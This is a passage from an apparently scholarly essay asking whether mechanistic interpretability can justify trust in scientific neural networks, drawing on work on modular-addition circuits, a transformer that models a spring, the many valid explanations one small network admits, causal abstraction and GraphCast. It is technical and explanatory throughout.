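Explanatory Optimism is mainly a conjecture about concepts. People will already have some of the concepts that a network uses, and could learn others with enough time, good explanations and memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call any that remain beyond human understanding alien concepts. The conjecture implies that few or none of these are important to what networks do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this with the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and hope that minds above some threshold can likewise explain one another. However, they give no argument that the conjecture is true, and they leave it to others to define the relevant class of complexity.

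If even the weak form is false, they say, researchers in mechanistic interpretability should consider working on something else. Scientists might not have to give up so quickly, because they only need to understand the particular network they want to use. A small network that estimates rainfall from a few dozen numbers might contain no alien concepts even if a large language model is full of them. But a network that forecasts better than any physical model is presumably using something the physical models lack, and an alien concept would be most likely to occur there. Researchers might then understand everything about the network except what makes its forecasts better.

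Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, because biologists have often had to invent concepts for unfamiliar things. One group of researchers has already done this for a network that classifies images. They found units that respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one, which helps to separate an object from a blurred background. No ordinary word described this, so they called the units high-low frequency detectors.

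### Methods from the life sciences

Even if people could understand a network's algorithm, they would still have to find it. Kästner and Crook propose studying a complex network as biologists study an organism, because training has organised it in ways that nobody planned. Rabiza (2024) makes a similar case in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). Both recommend three activities from the life sciences. Decomposition divides what the system does into simpler tasks. Localisation finds the part that performs each task. Recomposition puts the parts back together, in a model or a working copy, to check that they produce the original behaviour.

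Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers noticed units that seemed to respond to curves. They generated images that activated each unit strongly, sorted the units of the first five layers into families, and traced the connections from the curve units back to the input. They concluded that the circuit, which contains about 50,000 weights, can be described in three steps: early units detect small patches of contrast, later ones combine these into lines and slight bends, and the curve units combine those into curves.

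To rule out the possibility that the units were responding to particular curved objects in the training photographs, the researchers showed the units artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The units responded to all of them. One researcher then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the description, and this network responded to the same images very similarly to the trained circuit. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one the description would probably have failed if it were false.

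They also give an example of how such knowledge is useful. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and let them predict similar ones.

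Biologists still do not fully understand the brain, but Kästner and Crook argue that neural networks are easier to study, because researchers know every weight and can alter any part as precisely as they like. Size may be less of an obstacle than it appears, since the same patterns often recur within a network. In InceptionV1, many units detect the same shape at different angles, so a researcher who understands one mostly understands the rest.

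Rabiza is more cautious. The curve circuit accounts for about one per cent of InceptionV1, which has 22 layers and between five and six million weights. In some complex systems, each part's behaviour depends so heavily on the others that studying the parts separately reveals little. Researchers may have to settle for small local mechanisms, as neuroscientists often do. Rabiza also doubts that a part-by-part account of a network amounts to knowledge of its overall algorithm, which Creel calls functional transparency. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because scientists need the overall algorithm to judge it as they would a simulation's equations. Recomposition is the best answer available, since someone who can build a working copy from a description must know how the parts fit together. Olah and colleagues rebuilt curve detection this way, but not dog recognition.

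Methods from biology also have little bearing on the target claim. A biologist who discovers that a pigeon steers by the Earth's magnetic field has explained how the pigeon navigates, but needs geophysics to know where following the field would take it off course.

### Knowing the function without the physics

The philosophers Boge and Grünke have argued that nothing researchers could learn about a network would give them the equivalent of geophysics in the pigeon's case. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, they compare networks with the simulations used at ATLAS, one of the large detectors at the CERN particle collider. These programs imitate a collision of two protons in stages, starting with the most energetic encounter between particles inside the protons. This encounter produces a shower of further particles, which join into composite ones, and the unstable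 ones then decay. A second program simulates how the remaining particles interact with the detector's materials.

The code has around a million lines, and probably no one could review all of it, so it is opaque by Humphreys's definition. Boge and Grünke still think physicists understand it fairly well, because physicists wrote it for a purpose and each part comes from a physical model. They can work out how the parts relate before they program anything. For example, they knew that the first stage and the shower can both generate the same final particles, which would make the simulation count some events twice, so they wrote a rule to reject the duplicates. The ATLAS-specific code has about 70,000 lines of comments, and its developers keep testing the parts separately and together.

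Boge and Grünke acknowledge that theory does not supply everything. Physicists cannot calculate from first principles how particles combine into composite ones, because the standard method fails at the low energies involved. Instead, they use rougher models with adjustable constants, much as climate modellers do for clouds. Boge and Grünke suspect that climate models are less transparent than ATLAS, since climate science has no controlled experiments and its models start from more varied assumptions.

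For networks, they separate how a machine learns from what it learns. They expect researchers to make good progress on how it learns by following a network through training. They consider what it learns a harder question, and illustrate this with an experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek. A network had learned to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy particle from ordinary ones. To find out which quantities it was using, the physicists reweighted the data until a chosen quantity carried no information, then measured how much worse the network did. They scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For one version of the particle, removing the information about mass reduced the score to about 0.5. For another version, which interacted only with particles of one handedness, the score stayed above 0.6 until they also removed information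 about the angles at which the debris flew out.

The experiment identified the right quantities, but the physicists knew where to look because they had put the particle into the simulation themselves. If a network detected signs of something unexpected in data from a new collider, they would have no existing model for choosing which quantities to remove.

This method compares inputs with outputs. Boge and Grünke argue that examining the network's internals would not be enough either. Even if researchers worked out the exact function that a network computes, they would not have a model of the underlying reality from which that function could be derived. Boge and Grünke call this lack model-opacity, and speculate that it might remain even for Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that could follow every step of any computation. No known procedure leads from a function that fits the data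 to the physics that explains it. They add that the problem is older than machine learning. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, but physicists could not explain it until early quantum theory.

In 2022 Boge developed the distinction between how a network learns and what it learns, and introduced the term w-opacity for not knowing what it has learned. Kästner and Crook take this to mean not knowing which information in the data the network exploits, and reply that mechanistic interpretability aims to find that out. This is a good reply about w-opacity, but it does not solve the earlier problem, because researchers could discover that a network relies on a certain combination of angles and still not know why nature produces that combination.

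The objection is strongest where there is no theory yet. The argument for reverse-engineering requires only that scientists can compare a recovered algorithm with what they already know about the target system, even if the algorithm does not itself explain that system. Scientists already know a great deal about particle collisions at familiar energies and about how air moves over a continent.

### Two imaginary networks

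Two hypothetical cases show how such a comparison might turn out. In one, engineers train a network to predict the future temperature of a cell of air from its present temperature, the temperature of its upwind neighbour and the wind speed. By chance, training produces exactly the rule a physicist would have written, the one given earlier for wind carrying warm or cool air along a line.

Researchers recover the rule and show it to a physicist, who recognises it and can defend the network the same way they would defend a simulation. Outside evidence supports the equation behind the rule, and the equation does not depend on the range of temperatures in the training data. The physicist also knows in advance that the rule will fail if the wind crosses more than one cell per step.

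The physicist can derive the rule from well-supported theory after training as well as before, so it doesn't matter that the network's weights began as random numbers. The network was just as accurate before the rule was recovered, but nobody could have defended it this way. Recovering the rule was therefore essential, although all the evidence about air came from physics.

In the other case, a network predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. Researchers understand it completely, and find that it uses epicycles, the small circles that ancient astronomers added to planets' paths. In simplified form, it calculates a position on a flat map with the Earth at the centre,

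x = 1.52 · cos(360° · t/687) − cos(360° · t/365)

y = 1.52 · sin(360° · t/687) − sin(360° · t/365)

where t is the time in days. A point travels round a large circle every 687 days, and Mars travels round a smaller circle centred on that point every 365 days. The predictions are good, and the recovery claim is true. But there is no such small circle in space.

A modern astronomer can see where the formula comes from. If Mars and the Earth both go round the Sun, subtracting the Earth's position from that of Mars gives these two terms. Boge and Grünke describe the difficulty here: someone who had never thought of putting the Sun at the centre could study the network for years without discovering the formula's origin. A good fit would not help, because enough circles can match almost any repeating path. Nor could anyone learn the distance to Mars from the network, since making both circles ten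 times larger would leave every predicted direction the same.

The difference would show up under extrapolation. If a comet passes close to Jupiter, the planet's gravity can throw it into a new orbit, but circles fitted to its old path would still predict that path. An astronomer who knows Newton's theory could still reasonably use the network for Mars, because its orbit changes very slowly. As with artificial viscosity, theory can show that a false assumption is harmless for a particular purpose.

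### A dilemma for the substitution

If a recovered algorithm agrees with established theory, or theory explains why it works, then that theory justifies the algorithm. Reverse-engineering has shown that the network may rely on the theory, but it has not replaced the theory. If theory does not support the algorithm, researchers have a new hypothesis about the target system. Finding that the network computes the algorithm provides no evidence for the hypothesis beyond the network's track record, so researchers have to test it like any other.

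Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, reaches a similar position by comparing learned models with toy models such as Schelling's chessboard. Philosophers call a toy model autonomous if it does not belong to a well-confirmed theory, and an autonomous model shows only how something could happen. Sullivan thinks the same is true of most learned models until evidence from outside the model links them to their targets. For a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs, someone has to translate its weights into features that people understand, such as differences in pigment, and then connect those features to the disease. Reverse-engineering might translate the weights, but connecting the features to the disease requires medical evidence.

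The dilemma rules out the strongest version of the argument, in which understanding the network would be enough by itself. It leaves a weaker version in which recovery warrants trust when scientists combine it with evidence about the target. This is still worth having, even when the algorithm is new. Balmer's formula was

λ = B · n² / (n² − 4)

where λ is the wavelength, B is about 364.5 nanometres and n is a whole number from 3 upwards. Setting n to 3 gives 656 nanometres, the red line of hydrogen. Balmer had no theory to support this, but anyone could put in a larger n and check whether hydrogen produced a line at that wavelength, and the formula passed such tests. If the same relation had been hidden among a network's weights, scientists could have checked the network's outputs, but they would not have known that there was a simple rule to test or, later, for quantum theory to explain.

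### Theory in the training data

A defender of learned models could object that the dilemma treats them as if they started with no theory. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that no scientific use of machine learning (ML) is free of theory. No one can draw conclusions about new cases from old ones without background assumptions, as philosophers have recognised since Hume. Scientists bring in such assumptions when they define the problem, collect and clean the data, and design, train and evaluate the network. Andrews criticises Boge for claiming that simulation starts by conceptualising the target whereas deep learning starts by conceptualising the data. This criticism seems right, since engineers who decide that a weather network should receive temperature, wind and humidity at certain heights have already relied on meteorology.

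Weather networks are an especially good example, because physical models help to produce their training data. Instruments have never measured the whole atmosphere at once, and over the oceans there are large gaps. Meteorologists fill them by reanalysis, in which they run a physical forecasting model over past decades and repeatedly correct it with the observations that exist. For a single temperature, the simplest form of the correction is

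corrected value = forecast + K · (observation − forecast)

where K is between 0 and 1, and is larger the more reliable the observation is compared with the forecast. If the forecast is 20 degrees, a thermometer reads 18, and the two are equally reliable, K is 0.5 and the record says 19. Where there is no observation nearby, the record simply contains the forecast. The best-known reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and many learned weather models have trained on it, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns from examples that partly come from the equations of motion.

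This does not give the network theoretical grounding. A correct adding program could produce the lookup table, but the table would still fail on larger numbers. Similarly, the network that Rasp and colleagues trained on a physical simulation's output failed on a warmer planet. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include any prior knowledge or concepts scientists bring to a problem. All learned models depend on theory in that sense, but defenders of simulations appeal more narrowly to well-tested laws that determine particular steps of the computation.

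Theory in the training data makes a network more likely to have learned something physicists would recognise, which is a reason to examine how it works, but it also makes the findings harder to interpret. If researchers found that a network trained on ERA5 obeyed a known law of motion, they would have a reason to trust the network but little new evidence for the law, since the law had helped to produce the data. An unfamiliar rule for rainfall would be even harder to interpret. ERA5's rainfall comes from the forecasting model, which relies on parametrisations for clouds, so the rule might describe the atmosphere, or it might reproduce the European Centre's approximations.

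## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered

The recovery claim has its strongest support in networks that do arithmetic. These networks are small enough for researchers to examine every weight, and anyone can check whether a proposed algorithm gives the right sums. This makes the target claim easy to settle, leaving only the recovery claim in question.

The best-studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clock arithmetic has a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a modulus of 113. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised these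 pairs, and its accuracy on the others stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call such a late improvement grokking. The network had evidently learned a method that worked on new pairs, and Nanda identified it by studying the weights.

### Addition as rotation

The network begins by turning each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes the pair of coordinates

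cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. With k = 5, each number is five places further round than the one before it.

Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

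sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

There is no separate step for taking the remainder, because going all the way round the circle leads back to the same point. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, using one more identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and it is lower for every other answer. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds up the results:

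score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), summed over the frequencies k

The answer with the highest total wins.

An example is 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7 and a single frequency, k = 1. The correct answer is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Each number is about 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give a cosine of 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and a sine of −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78, which is the point for the number 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, while 0 and 2 score about 0.62, 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90.

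With a modulus of 113, one frequency is hardly enough. Neighbouring points are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the best wrong answer scores about 0.998, and a tiny arithmetic error in the network could make it score higher than the correct one. Switching to another frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime and the numbers always fill the same 113 positions. Combining frequencies does help, because each puts different numbers next to each other, so a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. Nanda's network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

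### Evidence that the network does this

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue to the algorithm in the weights that turn numbers into activations. They analyzed these weights with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present with any strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to arise by chance.

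The researchers then looked at the weights that convert the middle layer's activations into scores. These weights had almost exactly the form the algorithm requires, a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55 per cent left over. The middle layer's activations along the ten corresponding directions matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation. The formula for the scores, with one fitted coefficient for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variation in about 1.4 million scores.

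They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, whereas removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70 per cent. Keeping only the ten directions in the middle layer halved the loss, and deleting only those directions made the network do worse than random guessing.

This is about as good as evidence for a recovered algorithm gets, but it is incomplete. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 79 did not closely fit a formula with a single frequency. The unexplained part of the network seems to be mostly noise, since the network usually did better without it. The researchers could be confident of this because they could test every possible input. A weather network can't be tested on every possible state of the atmosphere, so an unexplained part that looks like noise might still matter in untested conditions.

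Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers see a change that tests of the outputs missed. They measured how well the network did at different points in training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the algorithm gradually formed, turning the network from something like the lookup table described earlier into something that could add. Performance on unseen pairs hardly changed during that period. The memorised answers then faded and accuracy rose sharply.

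### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks trained on the same task use a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59 and altered the transformer's attention, the step that combines information from different positions in the input. Attention normally weights each position by an amount that depends on the input, which lets the network multiply two quantities. When the researchers held these weights constant, the network could no longer multiply that way, but it still learned to add perfectly. They called its algorithm the Pizza and the one Nanda had found the Clock.

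A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the average of the two points. The midpoint falls inside the circle, at

cos(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

so it lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, and the network has to work out which line it is, much like finding the slice of pizza that a piece of pepperoni is on. It can do this with absolute values, which a network produces more easily than products. The resulting scores are

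score(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks all the scores when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7, the first factor is 0.62, so the correct answer scores 0.62 and the runner-up 0.39. For 1 + 4, which are almost opposite, the scores are 0.22 and 0.14. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, although their sums differ.

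Anyone who knows the algorithm can therefore predict where the network is most likely to fail, as a programmer can for a simulation with too long a time step. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by leaving each network only one of its circles. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall and to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Complete Pizza networks avoid the problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on all of them.

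The researchers also distinguished the two algorithms in other ways. Because a Pizza network averages its inputs, a slight change to the representation of either number should affect the scores equally. This symmetry measured 99 per cent in the network with constant attention and 33 per cent in the ordinary transformer. When only one circle was left in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

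So Clock and Pizza are the algorithms of different networks, which the tests could tell apart, rather than competing interpretations of the same network. In practice, working out one network's algorithm may be little help in understanding the next, even if it has the same task and similar accuracy. As the researchers increased attention from zero to full strength, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Many used neither. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had arranged the numbers in circles, as had 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest had arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms for others to work out. A forecasting centre that retrained its network every year might therefore have to repeat the whole investigation each time.

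### The middle layer as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out a gap in both studies. Earlier researchers could run the network on every input, so they knew what went into the middle layer and what came out, but they had not explained how the units turned one into the other. In a Pizza network, the layer has to double an angle, from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). No single unit can do this. Each applies a fixed function, ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

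Yip and colleagues found that each unit has its own offset angle φ. The unit's activation is roughly proportional to ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], and the network multiplies it by cos(wc + 2φ) before adding it to the score for c. The offsets are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into thin rectangles, with each unit supplying one rectangle. With infinitely many units, the sum would become an integral that has an exact answer:

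∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs, apart from a constant. Together, the units approximately double an angle by numerical integration, though no single unit does so.

This explanation let the researchers bound the layer's error as a mathematician would bound a simulation's discretisation error. Each rectangle has some error because the curve rises or falls between the point that sets the rectangle's height and the rectangle's edge. The part of the curve that does the doubling never has a slope steeper than 2, so the height cannot be wrong by more than twice the distance from that point. Adding up the worst cases gives a bound on the total error that depends only on the network's weights and holds for every input. For the main network's four frequencies, the bound was between 48 and 70 per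 cent of the average size of the integral.

The actual error, which Yip and colleagues found by trying all the inputs, was between 3 and 5 per cent, so the bound was 11 to 16 times larger than the actual error. They attribute this gap to their incomplete understanding, since they could not efficiently account for errors in different parts of the curve that cancel out. The bound also covers only this one step, and is far from a proof that the network adds correctly. But it can be computed without running the network, which would be very useful for a network with too many possible inputs to try. They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151, every unit used the same frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation requires, and in those networks the measured errors were below 10 per cent in 82 per cent of cases.

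They also found that the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in their main network's complete scores and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though the network's constant attention prevented it from running the Clock algorithm in the usual way. The Clock formula fitted better because most units also carried a weaker signal at twice the main frequency. This signal contributes most to the correct answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weakest, so the combined scores resemble the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues had noticed similar extra circles but thought they had little effect on the answers. Someone who relied on the scores alone would have attributed the wrong algorithm to the network. For the same reason, the 95 per cent fit that Nanda and colleagues reported would not have been convincing without their evidence from the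 weights and the middle layer.

### Multiplication and images

More recent work has extended these results to other tasks and kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model receives two images that represent numbers and must generate the image for their sum. In the simplest version, with one image per number, the model's internal features were periodic and combined according to the same trigonometric identities.

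Modular multiplication had seemed harder to understand. Networks learned it just as well, but a Fourier transform of their weights showed almost every frequency, and researchers suspected a different and less intelligible algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the confusion to the choice of transform. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 5, and 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. When the numbers are ordered by exponent before the transform is applied, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to be adding exponents on a circle.

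Researchers had the right data about multiplication but analyzed it the wrong way, so a failure to find an algorithm is weak evidence that a network's workings are alien to us. The case also supports Boge and Grünke's point about particle physics, because the solution depended on knowing what to look for. Trigonometric identities, numerical integration and discrete logarithms were all in textbooks long before anyone found them in a network.

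Whether networks have learned one algorithm or several also depends on how abstract the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task, although earlier researchers had found different circuits in different networks. At that level of abstraction, Clock and Pizza might count as two versions of one method. The more detailed description is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular network, because only one of the two versions has trouble with opposite numbers.

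### A mass on a spring

Addition has no physical target system. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, came closer to scientific modelling by studying networks that predict the motion of a mass on a spring, a system known as the simple harmonic oscillator. Its position x obeys

d²x/dt² + 2γ · dx/dt + ω² · x = 0

where ω determines how fast the mass oscillates and γ how strongly friction damps it. They trained 25 small transformers on simulated series of positions and velocities. Each network had to predict the next position and velocity from those before. The spring and the time step Δt varied from one series to another, so the network had to infer them from the motion.

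The researchers began with no friction (γ = 0). They guessed that the networks would use a numerical method, and drew up a list of three that scientists already use for equations like this. A linear multistep method combines the states and rates of change from several earlier steps. A Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds corrections in rising powers of Δt. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest position x and velocity v by four numbers that give the exact result:

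x_new = cos(ωΔt) · x + (sin(ωΔt)/ω) · v

v_new = −ω·sin(ωΔt) · x + cos(ωΔt) · v

For short steps, the methods nearly agree. If ω is 1 and the mass starts at rest at x = 1, its exact position after one second is 0.54, and a third-order Taylor expansion gives 0.50. After a single step of three seconds, the exact position is −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.50. Some of the training series had steps almost as long as a full oscillation, so a network that relied on such an approximation would have done badly on them.

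To find out which method the networks were using, the researchers looked for the intermediate quantity that each method calculates, such as the four numbers in the matrix exponential. They tested whether a probe could read this quantity from the activations, whether networks that encoded it better also predicted better, and how much of the variation in the activations it explained. They also replaced a network's activations with ones reconstructed from that quantity alone and checked whether the network still predicted better than a simple guess.

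| Test (no friction) | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe result | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential did best on every test. The replacement test is the most informative because it intervenes on the network. Of the 25 networks, 18 passed it. When the researchers reconstructed the activations with a different time step, the networks' predictions shifted as if the time step had really changed. The other two methods probably scored as well as they did because their quantities are closely related to the matrix exponential. They got similar scores on the probe and the variation test when applied to artificial activations that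 contained only the matrix exponential.

For springs with friction, the evidence mostly disappeared. The matrix exponential's probe result fell to 0.54, and the method explained at most 16 per cent of the variation in the activations. All three methods together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the networks were using a method that was not on their list, perhaps a new one. Although their method was not identified, the networks worked well, and some that had trained only on springs that oscillate before coming to rest could also predict heavily damped springs, which return to rest without oscillating.

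Even without friction, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that transformers use the matrix exponential method. The researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out other methods operating alongside it. One that they did not test needs only the last two positions:

x_next = 2·cos(ωΔt) · x_latest − x_previous

This rule is also exact, and it works for the velocities too. A network that used it would have to encode cos(ωΔt), which also appears in the matrix exponential, so the network might score fairly well on some of the same tests. Comparing three candidates can show which fits best, but not that the right one is among them.

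### Thousands of readings of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of a single network would pass the usual tests. They chose a network so small that they could list nearly all the candidate explanations. It had two inputs and two middle layers of three units each, and it computed XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

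The researchers first followed the usual procedure of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They deleted parts of the network in every combination, kept each remainder that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to label its units as logical steps that fitted their activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. Next they started from an algorithm and searched for places where the network might be running it. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed the tests perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

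The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the middle layers grew from two units each to five, and no network had only one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity.

These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for the modular-addition networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can easily agree with the network on all of them, whereas the formula Nanda and colleagues proposed had to match more than a million scores. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical operations at once, at least up to four. Their test for circuits is fairly lenient too, because it shows that some of the units could do the job alone, but the complete network might use others.

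Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its answers. That task also has only two possible answers, so the result doesn't prove that the problem affects networks with richer outputs. No one can check by listing all the circuits in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large networks should explain why.

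### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers apply a theory called causal abstraction when they search a network for a given algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of shapes and has to determine whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers might propose that it first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They take the activations that seem to store the first result in one run, patch them into another run, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of these swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange-intervention accuracy. If it is 100 per cent, supporters of the method conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

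To make the swap, researchers need a rule, called an alignment map, for translating between the network's activations and the steps of the algorithm. Most researchers use a linear map, which matches each step's result to particular directions in the activations, but the theory also allows non-linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if there is no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for the task under fairly weak assumptions.

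The reason is roughly that a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. A complicated map could use that information to compute the algorithm's intermediate results, then translate them back into activations that produce the right output. The test would then measure the map's abilities rather than the network's.

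Sutter and colleagues showed that, in practice, an algorithm can be matched to a network that has not learned it. On a task of comparing pairs, they reached more than 80 per cent accuracy with networks whose weights were still random. They also tested language models on sentences such as "After Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna". Using a flexible map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models that could not do the task.

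Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that networks sometimes store information this way. But if researchers allow any map, a perfect score means nothing, and there is no accepted rule for how much complexity to permit. Sutter and colleagues found that the further training had progressed, the simpler the map needed for a perfect score. The simplicity of the map therefore seems to be part of the evidence, though nobody can say exactly how to weigh it.

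The result undermines the account of modular addition less. Nanda and colleagues translated activations with a Fourier transform, a linear map that mathematicians had defined long before. They could choose which frequencies to keep, but they could not adjust the transform to fit the network. The transform in *The Discrete-Log Clock* puts the numbers in an order that the mathematics of multiplication determines up to the choice of base, so it is less contrived than it looks. Researchers have far more freedom when they train an alignment map until the swaps succeed, so success is weaker evidence for the algorithm. They could at least repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If that network also passes, passing is no evidence for the algorithm.

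### Choosing between explanations

Perhaps it doesn't matter that several explanations pass. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. They describe an exchange in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions might work by activating pathways the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still allowed accurate prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues also compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but predict the same results.

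The comparison with mechanics is too reassuring, because physicists can prove that the two formulations agree for the systems that both describe, while researchers usually know only that their rival explanations of a network agree on the inputs they have tested. A scientist who wants to extrapolate with the network needs to know whether the explanations still agree in the new conditions. It makes no difference which of 85 circuits computes XOR if all of them carry out the same steps, but it would matter a great deal whether the storm forecast in the earlier example depends on wind shear or on the time of year.

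The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers state what quantity they are trying to establish, which kinds of intervention they have in mind, and which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. They could then say when a conclusion should carry over to new cases. On this approach, a study that finds many explanations can still be useful if the researchers claim only what all the explanations consistent with their evidence have in common.

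Listing the remaining explanations also shows what to test next. In the study of springs, the matrix exponential and the rule based on two earlier positions give the same prediction for any real spring. But if someone made a fake series by altering only the latest velocity, the matrix exponential would usually predict a different next position, while the other rule's prediction would stay the same.

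## What has been found inside scientific models

An algorithm for forecasting hurricanes is much harder to check than one for addition, and researchers have yet to recover a complete forecasting algorithm from a working weather model. In large scientific networks they have mostly found individual features, and for each one they can test whether it matches something real in the target system and whether the network uses it. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, say that these checks are crucial for trust because they show whether a model relies on meaningful patterns or on artefacts. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network, seems to contain both.

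### Cyclones inside GraphCast

GraphCast covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and describes the weather around each point with a list of 512 numbers. In each of 16 layers, the network updates every point's list using information from connected points. It then converts the lists into a forecast for six hours ahead, which can be fed back in to forecast further ahead. GraphCast has 36.7 million weights and was trained on 40 years of ERA5, the reanalysis described earlier.

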